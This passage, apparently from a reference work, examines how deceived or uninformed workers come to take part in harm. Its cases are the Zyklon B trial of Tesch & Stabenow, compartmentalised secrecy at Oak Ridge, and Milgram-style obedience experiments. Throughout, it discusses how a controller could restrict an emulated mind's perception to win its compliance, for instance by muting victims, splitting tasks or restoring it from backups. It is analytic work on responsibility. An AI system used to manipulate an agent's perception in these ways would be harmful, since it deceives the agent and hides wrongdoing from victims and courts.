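The prosecution also argued that the size of the orders was evidence of what the firm knew. Auschwitz was the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and by early 1944 it was receiving nearly two tons a month. The firm's chief bookkeeper, Alfred Zaun, gave the British detailed sales figures, which Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme reprints. The last row of the table comes from *Report of Professor Robert Jan van Pelt*, by the architectural historian who was an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving.

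| Zyklon B sold by Tesch & Stabenow | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| To all customers | 79,069 kg | 119,458 kg |
| To Auschwitz | 7,479 kg | 12,175 kg |
| To Sachsenhausen | 1,438 kg | 2,914 kg |
| Auschwitz as a share of all sales | 9% | 10% |
| Auschwitz as a share of sales to concentration camps | 82% | 65% |

Weinbacher was on trial for his life. His lawyer replied that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the gas for half a million murders, or even a million, would not have been noticeable among the deliveries for delousing. The arithmetic was sound. Van Pelt estimates that the SS needed between 250 and 500 kilograms to murder the 250,000 people it gassed at Auschwitz in 1943, or 2 to 4 percent of what the firm sold to the camp that year.

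Auschwitz still bought a suspicious amount. In 1942 it held about as many prisoners as Sachsenhausen, by van Pelt's rough figures, and bought five times as much gas. But it had a typhus epidemic that year, and many of its barracks were so bad that nobody could keep them clean. Majdanek, where the SS also gassed people, bought less per prisoner than Sachsenhausen, so comparing orders would not have revealed the killing there.

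Van Pelt eventually found more than a ton of gas at Auschwitz in 1943 for which he knew of no innocent use. To do so, he had to work out the volume of the delousing rooms, the barracks and the goods wagons, and how often the SS fumigated each of them. The sales ledger in Hamburg contained none of this. An attentive clerk reading it could have asked what Auschwitz was doing with so much insecticide, but would have needed somebody outside the office to answer. An emulation in a virtual office would be in the same position, except that its controller could also supply the answer.

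Two years later, an American court at Nuremberg considered much the same evidence. The chemical company IG Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, and some of its directors sat on the Degesch board. According to the Mazal Library's copy of the judgment, the judges accepted that Degesch supplied the SS with large quantities of the gas and that the SS used it for mass murder. But they held that neither the volume nor the destination proved that the directors knew about the killing, because crowded camps needed insecticide anyway. BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* adds that sales did not rise significantly after the mass killing at Auschwitz began. BASF was part of IG Farben and has an interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with Hayes's 1 percent figure.

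### Two convictions and an acquittal

The Judge Advocate told the court that it must be sure of three facts:

1. Allied nationals had been gassed with Zyklon B.
2. Tesch & Stabenow had supplied the gas.
3. The accused knew that it was for killing people.

There was little serious dispute about the first. Tesch's lawyer questioned the second, arguing that other firms could have supplied Auschwitz, but the case depended mainly on the third.

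No witness said Weinbacher had read the travel report or talked to Tesch about killing people. Weinbacher testified that he read some of the reports but had too many to read them all, and that he had never had a summary of what any one customer bought. The prosecutor replied that whatever Tesch knew, Weinbacher must have known too, since he ran the firm for most of the year and had access to every file. The Judge Advocate conceded that there was no direct evidence against Weinbacher and said the prosecution relied on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself". He also asked whether a man who earned a commission on profits was likely to constantly watch one of the firm's less profitable activities, which could count in Weinbacher's favour.

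The court convicted Weinbacher anyway, along with Tesch, and the British hanged both men on May 16, 1946. KZ-Gedenkstätte Neuengamme's *The Curiohaus Trials in Hamburg* explains that the judges were army officers without legal training as judges, and that they did not have to give reasons. Nobody can say which evidence persuaded them, and the convicted men could not appeal. The case against Weinbacher looks thin. He may well have known, but the claim that he "must have known" is inferred from how offices work, and busy deputies sometimes leave reports unread.

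Drosihn had been inside three camps and, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, had taught courses for the SS, which he denied at the trial. But he had no say in sales. He was charged with supplying the gas, and the Judge Advocate told the court that no amount of knowledge about its use could make him guilty unless he could influence or prevent its supply to Auschwitz. The court acquitted him, and he returned to the firm as a partner.

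This excuse is narrow. After the verdict, Tesch's lawyer pleaded that the SS would have got what it wanted without Tesch, and the court still sentenced him to death. Tesch controlled the orders, so he was responsible for the gas even if another supplier could have provided it. By the same reasoning, an emulation that does a job could not excuse itself on the grounds that another copy would have done it. But an emulation that only works in the same virtual office might be in Drosihn's position.

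Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that Sehm and Biagini said they had known, yet nobody was prosecuting them. The law report does not mention Sehm, Biagini or Uenzelmann refusing any work or warning anyone outside the firm, apart from Sehm's talk with Pook. They had good reason to be afraid. Still, at least three people in one office had apparently learned the secret, and the gas kept going to Auschwitz.

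### What the law expects a deceived worker to notice

Tesch was a businessman supplying a customer, whereas soldiers and officials often say that they were obeying a superior. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, limits that defence. It excuses someone who obeyed a criminal order only if they had a legal duty to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". The treaty treats any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

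An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of such an order in 1958, when it said that a black flag flies above a manifestly unlawful order. The court was judging border policemen who had shot villagers coming home after a curfew they hadn't heard about. The men of the German submarine U-852 should have recognized their commander's order as manifestly unlawful in 1944, when he told them to fire on shipwrecked sailors clinging to rafts and wreckage. A British-led court convicted the commander and four of his crew in the first trial at the Curiohaus, the Hamburg hall where Tesch later stood trial.

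A controller could hide the signs that an order is unlawful. "Fire on the vehicle" is a lawful order in a training exercise, so an emulated drone pilot who believes it is in one sees nothing wrong with the order. The translator who thinks the letters concern fraud has no reason to object either. Article 33 covers people who know what they are doing but are mistaken about whether it is legal, while the pilot and the translator are mistaken about the facts. Elsewhere, the treaty generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction, so a genuine mistake about the facts can clear someone. Article 33 would help an emulation refuse only if its feed showed enough of the truth for it to recognise that the order was unlawful.

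A worker might also suspect the truth and take care not to confirm it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and many courts treat it as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the United States Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. Lawyers still disagree about whether wilful blindness is enough for the International Criminal Court.

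Weinbacher would have been wilfully blind if he had left the travel reports unread because he suspected what was in them, but at worst careless if he had simply been too busy to read them. The prosecution did not argue the point, since the charge was that he knew. In laboratory experiments, many people avoid information that might oblige them to act less selfishly, so he may have avoided the reports deliberately.

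It is hard for an emulation to be wilfully blind when someone else controls everything it perceives. If it asks what its work is for and is told a lie, it has done what the law could reasonably expect. It has a weaker defence if it has guessed the answer and stops asking. The same is true if it agrees beforehand that its controller will restore it from a backup whenever it becomes suspicious, because it has then arranged its own ignorance.

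The law can treat a worker who suspects nothing as an innocent agent, a person through whom somebody else commits a crime. In an English case of 1840, a mother gave a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, to the woman who was nursing her baby, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself, and the five-year-old was guilty of nothing. The Rome Statute similarly covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that other person is also guilty.

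If Tesch had been telling the truth, he would have been something like an innocent agent of the SS. A fully deceived emulation would be one too, if courts treated it as a person, and the guilt would belong to its controller. This is fair to the emulation, but it helps the victims only if someone can later prove what happened. In Hamburg the proof came largely from office staff who had learned incriminating facts and survived the war. A deceived emulation would have little to tell a court, and its controller could delete it the same day.

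## Oak Ridge: tens of thousands of workers who were not told

The staff of Tesch & Stabenow could learn about the gassings from a file in their own office. In Tennessee, the United States Army kept most of its workers from seeing any file that would have revealed what their work was for. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 it began building the town of Oak Ridge, whose plants would separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238.

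On August 6, 1945, an American aircraft dropped a bomb containing uranium from Oak Ridge on Hiroshima. The bomb killed between 90,000 and 166,000 people within four months, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Life at Oak Ridge*. Most of the people who had produced the uranium found out what they had been making when President Truman announced the attack that day.

### Keeping the needle on the line

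The Army's rules allowed employees to have only the classified information their jobs required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the Army applied these rules. People worked in small teams that were not to inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers divided up the blueprints so that nobody could tell much about a plant from one set. They had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and they split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could guess the purpose.

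Badges showed how much a person was allowed to know. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers and junior technical staff usually wore red or blue badges, while the leading scientists, who generally knew that the goal was a bomb, wore white. Even residents over 12 needed a badge, and the Y-12 National Security Complex (2013) counts seven gates into the area. Officials began censoring letters in the project's secret towns about midway through the war. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, they checked all mail and removed anything about the place or the work. Someone who controlled what an emulated mind perceives could withhold information without gates or censors.

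The Y-12 plant separated uranium with 1,152 machines called calutrons. Each one vaporised a uranium compound, charged the particles and sent them through a magnetic field, which bent the paths of the lighter ones slightly more. The physicists who invented the process assumed that running it would take people with doctorates. According to Bill Wilcox, a Y-12 chemist interviewed for the oral-history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project, the company operating the plant proposed to mark a red line on each meter and tell the operator which knob would bring the needle up to it. He said that in a week-long contest, young women with a high-school education produced more than the physicists, who kept adjusting the controls.

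Ruth Huddleston was one of these operators. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ruth Huddleston's Interview*, recorded in 2018, she describes sitting on a stool for eight hours at a time and correcting gauges that strayed too far left or right. If she could not bring one back, she called a supervisor. Workers in other jobs were told just as little. Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, quotes Mary Anne Bufard, a laundry worker who held each clean uniform up to an instrument and sent it back for another wash if she heard clicking. Nobody told her until after the bombing that she was checking for radioactivity.

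The chemists could not do their jobs knowing so little. When Wilcox started work, an executive told him that the substance was uranium, that he would not hear the word again until after the war, and that he might go to jail if anyone heard him say it. From then on he called it "tuballoy". Secrecy also slowed work in the laboratories, where people had to solve problems rather than follow instructions. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier if compartmentalisation had not kept related findings apart. Szilard opposed the policy all his life and his figure is only an opinion, but other senior scientists also complained about delays. A controller could probably hide more from an emulation that only watches a meter than from one that has to work out why the meter is wrong.

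### How many people knew

About 75,000 people lived in Oak Ridge in 1945, and Y-12 alone employed 22,000. Employment across all Manhattan Project sites peaked at 125,310 in 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many workers stayed only briefly, so Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

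The best-known estimate of how many of the workers understood the project comes from a 1945 article in *Life* magazine, quoted in *What Was the Manhattan Project?* (Phelan, 2015). It said that perhaps a thousand people "were aware that work on atoms was involved" and that no more than a few dozen in the whole country knew the project's "full meaning". The second figure is much too low if it means everyone who knew the project was building a bomb. In July 1945, dozens of people at Oak Ridge alone signed a petition about how the government should use the weapon.

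Wilcox recalled, some sixty years later, that 73,000 of the town's 75,000 people had no idea what was going on. This is a rough guess that includes children. Donald Ross, a technical supervisor at Y-12, was sure that "lots of people knew that a bomb was being made" (*Donald Ross's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 2002). Both men had technical jobs and may have judged by the people around them. Nobody seems to have made a proper count, but it is reasonably clear that most of the workforce did not know and that far more people had worked it out than the Army had told.

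### What the workers guessed

Ross arrived in June 1943, aged nineteen, with eight or ten other recruits, including a physicist, several engineers and an electronics specialist. Their instructors described the separation process but not its purpose, and called uranium-235 "R" and uranium-238 "Q". On their first or second night, the recruits sat in a dormitory room with a recent physics textbook that anyone could have found in a library. By the end of the evening they had figured out what they were doing and why.

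To do this, they needed a book, one another, and what each of them had learned before the war. An emulation's controller could withhold the book and the colleagues, but it could not so easily remove the emulation's education, which is what it would have hired the emulation for.

People without scientific training also noticed clues, but did not know what to make of them. Railway wagons arrived at Oak Ridge full and left empty. By Wilcox's account, 3,000 came each week, and a railway representative asked an officer when the outgoing business would start. The finished uranium left in containers the size of coffee cups, inside a briefcase chained to a plain-clothes guard. Security officers collected rumours about the site, including one that Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife, was building a model socialist community there.

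One worker told his manager that he had watched two smokestacks for two months without seeing any smoke. He thought something funny was going on and said he was leaving. The stacks were there to draw in fresh air. He nearly counts as a refuser, but he objected because he had signed up for a war job and didn't seem to be doing one. Workers who are told nothing may well suspect that their work is useless before they suspect that it is terrible.

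### Why the guesses did not spread

LIFE reported on August 20, 1945, that workers who talked risked ten years in prison or a $10,000 fine. From 1943 the Army placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants, and other agents watched suspects while posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers.

In practice, an employee who let something slip usually received only a reprimand and a warning. The project's own history records more than 1,500 investigations of "loose talk" and other leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). When several Southern clergymen gave sermons comparing the energy in uranium-235 with the power of God, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

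According to the same history, people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. An official account is likely to flatter its workforce, but Huddleston's memories suggest much the same. Seventy years later, she was puzzled that she could not recall anyone at work ever saying "I wonder what we are doing". Her boyfriend was a soldier in Germany, and to someone in her position, asking questions might have seemed like a small betrayal of him.

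Managers could not explain the work, so they kept people busy and told them only that it was an important war job. The town's recreation association recognised that workers who never saw a result had nothing to take pride in, so it organised sport, including ten softball leagues with 81 teams. The managers' claim was true, and it gave people a reason to stay and not to ask questions. Many present-day data workers who don't know their client have no such cause to be loyal to.

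The secrecy failed against people who had decided to break it. Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall and David Greenglass passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*, security officers caught 1,500 minor offenders but missed the major ones. Soviet intelligence learned more about the bomb than most of the people producing its fuel knew. But the Army kept tens of thousands of ordinary workers from learning the purpose of their work from February 1943, when it broke ground for Y-12, until August 1945, even though they went to dances, rode buses, wrote to their families and could quit. An average of 6.6 percent of operating staff left the Oak Ridge plants each month, and more than half of those who left had resigned.

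### The news from Hiroshima

These workers learned the missing facts all at once from Truman's announcement. Robert Kupp, an engineer, remembered that the town "went wild". Ray Stein, another veteran, described people driving up and down the road, honking and shouting, and said that those with relatives overseas were especially happy. The local newspaper ran the headline "Workers Thrill as Atomic Bomb Secret Breaks". Another headline, "Oak Ridge Attacks Japan", credited the town with a part in the bombing.

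Mary Lowe Michel, a laboratory worker, sat in her dormitory room and cried as she heard the music and singing outside. It bothered her that "in my very small way" she had taken part in such a thing. When asked in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Mary Lowe Michel's Interview* whether others had felt the same, she said she was the only one she knew of.

More people may have felt as she did than she realised. Huddleston was at work when she heard, and her first thought was that her boyfriend would be coming home. Then reports came in of how many people had died, and she didn't much like "that idea that I had a part in it". She still didn't like it in 2018, though she also said that war is war and somebody has to do it. Ross came to wonder whether the second bomb had been necessary and whether a demonstration might have been enough. Wilcox, however, called his own work a privilege.

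These interviews are a poor sample. The interviewers reached people who had lived into old age and were willing to talk to a heritage project, and a worker who left Tennessee in disgust in 1945 was less likely to be among them. The interviewees may also have confused the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6 with the Japanese surrender the following week, and some of the celebrations they recalled were probably for the surrender.

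No one appears to have counted the workers who left because of what the bomb had done. More than 10,000 people left the Manhattan Project at the end of the war, many of them from Oak Ridge's plants. But Y-12 shut down its larger calutrons that September because another plant could do the job more cheaply, and it laid off about 10,000 people. A few resignations on grounds of conscience wouldn't stand out in the employment figures among so many layoffs. Huddleston resigned in 1945 because she was getting married and her husband didn't want her to work there.

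There was evidently no mass walkout, but that is little evidence of what the same people would have done if the Army had told them in 1944. By the time they knew, the uranium had already exploded, so refusing could not save anybody in Hiroshima. Their country was also at war with one that had attacked it, and most of them supported the cause. The announcement supplied the first three of the five facts on this reference's working list: real people, serious harm and their own contribution. It did not persuade most of them that the harm was wrongful, and many thought the bombing had saved the lives of soldiers they knew.

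What happened afterwards is a slightly better test, because some of the work continued and everybody now knew its purpose. Y-12's smaller calutrons ran for another year. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, kept enriching uranium for two decades, and in the 1950s Y-12 took on work for the hydrogen bomb. The managers evidently found enough willing people. Ross, who had been drafted near the end of the war, was offered an early discharge if he helped with the bomb tests at Bikini in 1946. He nearly accepted, but he had met his future wife and wanted to stay near her.

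### The scientists who knew in time

The scientists who knew they were building a bomb could have refused. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would get one first. Szilard had helped Albert Einstein write the 1939 letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the danger, as Gosling (2010) describes in *The Manhattan Project*. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that no German bomb was coming, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered.

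Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had come to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and by Christmas he was on his way back to Britain. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience. The authorities asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so he said he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Because his colleagues didn't know he had left on grounds of conscience, his example could hardly encourage them to do the same.

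In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why the others had stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work and meant to debate its use afterwards. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Most, he believed, had no great moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide.

Edward Condon, another physicist, did leave Los Alamos after about a month in 1943. He objected to the secrecy, which he said forced people to do an extremely difficult job with their hands tied. He went back to other war work.

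Those who had doubts about using the bomb mostly tried to change the government's mind. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and set off an arms race. The Franck report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. The same month, a panel of four senior scientists, including Los Alamos head J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

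Szilard then wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told in detail what terms it would have to accept and had still refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed the version dated July 17. Two related petitions collected 18 and 67 signatures at the Clinton Laboratories, the research site at Oak Ridge. Oppenheimer would not let Szilard's petition circulate at Los Alamos. The Army was slow to pass it on, and Truman probably never saw it.

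Even in Chicago, where opposition was strongest, few scientists wanted to rule out using the bomb on Japan. In a poll of 150 of them that July, 13 percent chose an option that would have kept it out of the war. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted to use it on Japan in a limited military demonstration and then offer another chance to surrender. The signatories asked for a warning or a demonstration but did not make their work conditional on getting one.

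Almost all of these scientists carried on, even though they understood the weapon, had months to think about it and would have been hard to replace. Phelan writes that most were "gravely conflicted" about their work. If so, the conflict seldom led them to resign. One confound is that the scientists, like the calutron operators, were helping their own side in a war they wanted it to win. But they cannot have stayed because it was too late for quitting to matter.

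The operators had even less chance to reconsider. When Germany surrendered, they did not know that fear of Germany was the reason for the bomb, so they could not ask whether the reason still held. They also would not have heard about the petitions a few miles away. Ross had worked out the purpose of his job by his second night at Oak Ridge, yet he was surprised to learn from a history book, only decades later, that many of the refugee scientists had lost interest once Germany was beaten.

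## Milgram's shock experiments with the victim hidden, heard and seen

At Józefów, the policemen who saw more also had better chances to slip away, and it is usually hard to separate such factors in historical events. In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tried to vary just one factor in a laboratory at Yale University by moving a victim step by step closer to the person hurting him.

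### How the experiment worked

Milgram advertised for people to help with a study of memory and paid them $4 plus carfare. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first group, 40 men between 20 and 50 who included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each met what seemed to be another volunteer, a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who was working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner". Both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer always became the teacher.

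An experimenter in a grey coat then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat down in front of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", with the last two marked only "XXX". The teacher had to test the learner on pairs of words and give him a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner got about three in four answers wrong, as planned, and received no shocks.

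If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, which began with "Please continue" and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended. Milgram counted teachers as fully obedient if they went all the way to 450 volts. The experimenter could not punish teachers for stopping, and they kept their pay either way.

Hardly anyone foresaw the results. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reports that he described the experiment to 110 people, all of whom expected to defy the experimenter at some point. Psychiatrists predicted that about one participant in a thousand would reach the last switch. People are evidently poor judges of what they would refuse to do. A controller would therefore learn little about whom to copy by asking candidates about their principles, and the answers would give little assurance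 that a principled person's emulation would be safe from misuse.

### From silence to touch

In the first pilot studies the learner made no sound. Milgram had expected the labels on the switches to make people stop, but "virtually every subject" continued to the last switch. Macmillan's textbook table *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* gives the figure as 100 percent. An article in The Psychologist explains that Milgram wanted to measure how people differed, which he couldn't do if everyone obeyed. He therefore had the learner bang on the wall, and in later versions moved him closer to the subject.

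| What the participant could perceive of the victim | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| No sound (pilot) | "Virtually every" participant |
| Pounding on the wall at 300 and 315 volts | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Complaints and screams through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The victim in the same room, seen and heard | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The same, but the participant had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

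In the version with the pounding, all 40 men kept going until it began, pressing the first 20 switches, including four labelled "Intense Shock". Fourteen men eventually quit, one of them saying, "He's banging in there. I'm gonna chicken out." Five of the 14 stopped straight after the first pounding and four after the second.

These men already knew from the labels that they were giving somebody severe shocks, but the pounding also suggested that the learner wanted to stop. Until then he had kept answering, which Milgram thought the teachers might take as a sign that he was still willing. The experimenter had also assured them that the shocks caused "no permanent tissue damage". Of the five facts on this reference's working list, the teachers knew that a real person was affected and that they were contributing, but they could easily doubt that the harm was serious or wrongful. When the victim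 was silent, they therefore lacked relevant information as well as the sight and sound of him.

Adding the learner's voice made almost no difference. The learner demanded to leave at 150 volts and was screaming by 270, yet only one fewer man continued to the final shock than when the learner had just pounded on the wall. Bringing him into the room had a larger effect, reducing the number from 25 men to 16. His presence gave the teachers little new information, since they could hear just as plainly through a wall that he was in pain and wanted to leave. This drop is therefore the best evidence in the series that perceiving a victim matters beyond knowing about him.

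Milgram suggested six reasons why obedience fell as the victim came closer. Seeing someone suffer might arouse sympathy that merely knowing about it does not. A visible victim is harder to put out of mind, and the connection between the switch and the scream is easier to see when both are in the same room. The other reasons depend less on what the teacher perceives. The victim can look back at the teacher and make him ashamed. The victim also becomes a possible ally against the experimenter, with whom the teacher would otherwise be alone. Finally, people learn in ordinary life not to hurt those close to them, and the habit may not extend to people at a distance. The experiments cannot separate these reasons. A controller who kept a victim out of an emulation's feed would remove most of these influences.

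Some participants made it harder for themselves to see or hear the learner. In pilot sessions where they could dimly see him through silvered glass, many turned their heads away while they continued to shock him. "I didn't want to see the consequences of what I had done," one explained. In later sessions, some read out the words loudly enough to drown out his protests.

Milgram concluded that moral judgement could not explain who refused, because shocking a helpless man is equally wrong at any distance. He thought people stopped when the strain of continuing became too great, and that walls, distance and the machine reduced that strain. He wrote that the teachers would have been more reluctant to hit the learner with their fists. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because a person can also judge the same act more harshly after seeing its effects.

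### All the conditions together

The distance series was part of a programme of 23 conditions, most with 40 participants and some with 20. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6 percent) were fully obedient. The silent pilot is not among these conditions, so the figure covers only conditions in which the victim made some protest.

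They coded the conditions on 14 features and analysed them together with logistic regression, a method that estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. Eight features predicted obedience. Seven of the results are easy to understand, since people were less likely to go to the end when:

- the learner was physically closer;
- the learner was a friend or relative;
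- they pressed the switch themselves instead of assisting someone who did;
- the experimenter was out of the room;
- the experimenter left the choice of shock to them;
- two experimenters disagreed;
- other teachers refused.

The eighth result was that people obeyed more when an apparent fellow participant gave the orders than when a scientist did. Haslam and colleagues suspect this result is unreliable. Obedience did not clearly change when the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start, or when the experiment took place in a dingy office in Bridgeport instead of at Yale. Features of the relationship between teacher and learner explained about as much of the variation in obedience as features of the experimenter did.

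"Predicted" is too strong a word for some of these results, because several of the features differed in only one condition. The evidence about friends and relatives all comes from 20 people, and the evidence about assistants from 40. A regression can't separate the effect of such a feature from the effect of anything else peculiar to that condition.

When the victim was a friend or relative in the next room, whom the teacher could hear but not see, only 3 of the 20 teachers went to the end, a smaller proportion than when the victim was a stranger in the same room as the teacher. Knowing who is being hurt can evidently stop people even when they can't see the victim. An emulated worker might therefore refuse to continue if its controller hid faces but let a familiar name through.

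In one variation, participants read out the word pairs while someone else pressed the shock switch. They could still hear the victim's protests, and 37 of the 40 continued to the last shock. They said the man at the switch was responsible. An emulation that performed one step in a long process would be in much the same position, even if its controller hid nothing from it.

### Doubts about Milgram's account

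Milgram wrote in 1963 that, with few exceptions, his participants believed the shocks were real. When he asked the first group how painful the last few shocks had been, on a scale that ended at 14, the average answer was 13.42. Haslam and colleagues are less confident, because many participants seem to have been sceptical and Milgram's own notes suggest that some conditions were hard to take seriously. If people found it easier to disbelieve in a victim they could not see, the distance series measured belief as well as perception. A participant who thinks the experiment is a hoax hasn't overcome his conscience, because he doesn't think anyone is suffering.

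The procedure was also less uniform than Milgram's publications imply. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went well beyond the four set replies, so some of the people whom Milgram counted as obedient might have been allowed to stop under the published rules. *The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter that reviews the early literature, reports that researchers who worked in Milgram's archive found several problems with relying on his account. According to Macmillan, some of them concluded that participants had been more distressed and less fully debriefed than he suggested. His 1974 book also leaves out the condition with friends and relatives, which produced more refusal than most others.

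An experimenter who improvised would probably have raised obedience in every condition, which alone would not explain why obedience fell as the victim came closer. But Milgram ran the conditions one after another, so something else might have changed between them.

A recent Polish experiment avoids that problem. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes how Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 men and women to four arrangements of teacher, learner and experimenter. For ethical reasons they stopped everyone at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. When the learner was in the same room as the teacher, 57 of 80 people pressed all ten switches, compared with 70 of 80 when he was in a different room. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in fifty experiments. The gap is narrower than Milgram's, but 150 volts is where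 his learner first demanded to be let out, so the Polish participants had less time and less reason to refuse.

Obedience also doesn't depend on people suspecting a trick. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* draws on experiments in which volunteers were ordered to give real shocks to another person. Only 27 of about 800 refused, 21 of them out of concern for others. However, no ethics committee would have allowed anything like the shock marked on Milgram's top switch, and it is easier to obey an order to give a shock that does no lasting damage.

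### A victim everyone knew was unreal

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues at University College London took the opposite approach to disbelief and told every participant from the start that the learner was a computer-generated woman. Each participant sat in a room whose walls were screens, wearing stereo glasses, with a real shock machine on the desk and a real experimenter alongside. Participants had 20 shocks to give. The experimenter reminded people who hesitated that they could stop whenever they wanted, but added that it would be best for the experiment if they continued.

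One group of 23 people saw and heard the woman throughout. She grew more and more uncomfortable, shouted that she wanted to stop and, at the second-to-last shock, slumped forward. The other 11 people saw her for a few seconds of introductions before a partition closed, and after that her answers appeared as text.

| | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 6 | 0 |
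| Said they had wanted to stop | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate at rest | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Average heart rate early in the test | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Average heart rate late in the test | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Median wait before the shock when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

Both groups' heart rates rose at first. They had fallen again by the end in the text group but kept rising in the group that could see the woman. Slater and colleagues also measured the electrical conductance of the skin on people's fingers, which rises with sweating and is a common sign of arousal. Around the time of the shocks, it was higher in people who could see the woman, and the difference appeared later in the test, when she was visibly distressed. Both groups turned the same dial and pressed the same button, so their movements cannot explain the difference.

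The participants' behaviour is more striking than their sweating. Towards the end, when the woman stopped answering, eight of those who could see her read the question out again, and nobody in the text group did. One participant called "Hello? Hello?" and, apparently worried, told the experimenter that she wasn't answering. Some said afterwards that they had to keep reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence* offers an explanation. People look around a good virtual scene by moving their heads and bodies, as they do in a real one, so the easiest assumption for the brain is that what they see is there.

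The number who actually stopped is weak evidence, however. Suppose that six of the 34 people were going to stop whichever group they were in. The chance that all six would land in the larger group is the number of ways to pick six people from 23, divided by the number of ways to pick six from 34:

100,947 ÷ 1,344,904 ≈ 0.075

Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05, and a two-sided test, which also allows for a difference in the other direction, gives about 0.145. Three of the six skipped only the last shock. Slater and colleagues also excluded one person in the group that saw her, who had quit after five shocks. Including that person would lower the one-sided figure to about 0.051, which is still weak evidence. The difference in how many people wanted to stop is better supported, with a reported probability of about 0.01. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well, but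 the analysis showed no sign that this explained the result.

The two groups differed in more than what they could see. The woman behind the partition never protested, even in writing, so nobody can tell whether people in the other group were reacting to the woman's face, her voice or her demand to be let go. Slater and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried a version with a visible woman who showed no discomfort, but only on three people, one of whom thought she looked uncomfortable anyway.

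### Protest, sympathy and a good cause

A later experiment helps to separate the effect of seeing a victim from that of hearing her protest. In *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020) put 60 men in a virtual room with a woman they could see throughout, while three virtual men urged them on. Of the 60, 51 gave her more than eight shocks. After the ninth she shouted "Let me out of here!", and only 33 went further. Since she was always visible, the drop probably came from what she said and how she said it. A controller might therefore get a good deal more compliance by muting a victim, even one who stayed in view.

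The same men had visited the laboratory a week earlier. Forty had sat in a virtual bar as one of a group of men who harassed a woman. Half of these then relived the scene in her body and half in the body of another man. Seven of the 20 who had been the woman later gave more than 12 shocks, compared with 14 of the 20 who had been men both times. The remaining 20 had seen an empty bar, and ten of them gave more than 12. The groups were small, so the results only suggest that earlier experiences affect how many shocks people give. An emulation's controller would supply those earlier experiences as well as the present scene.

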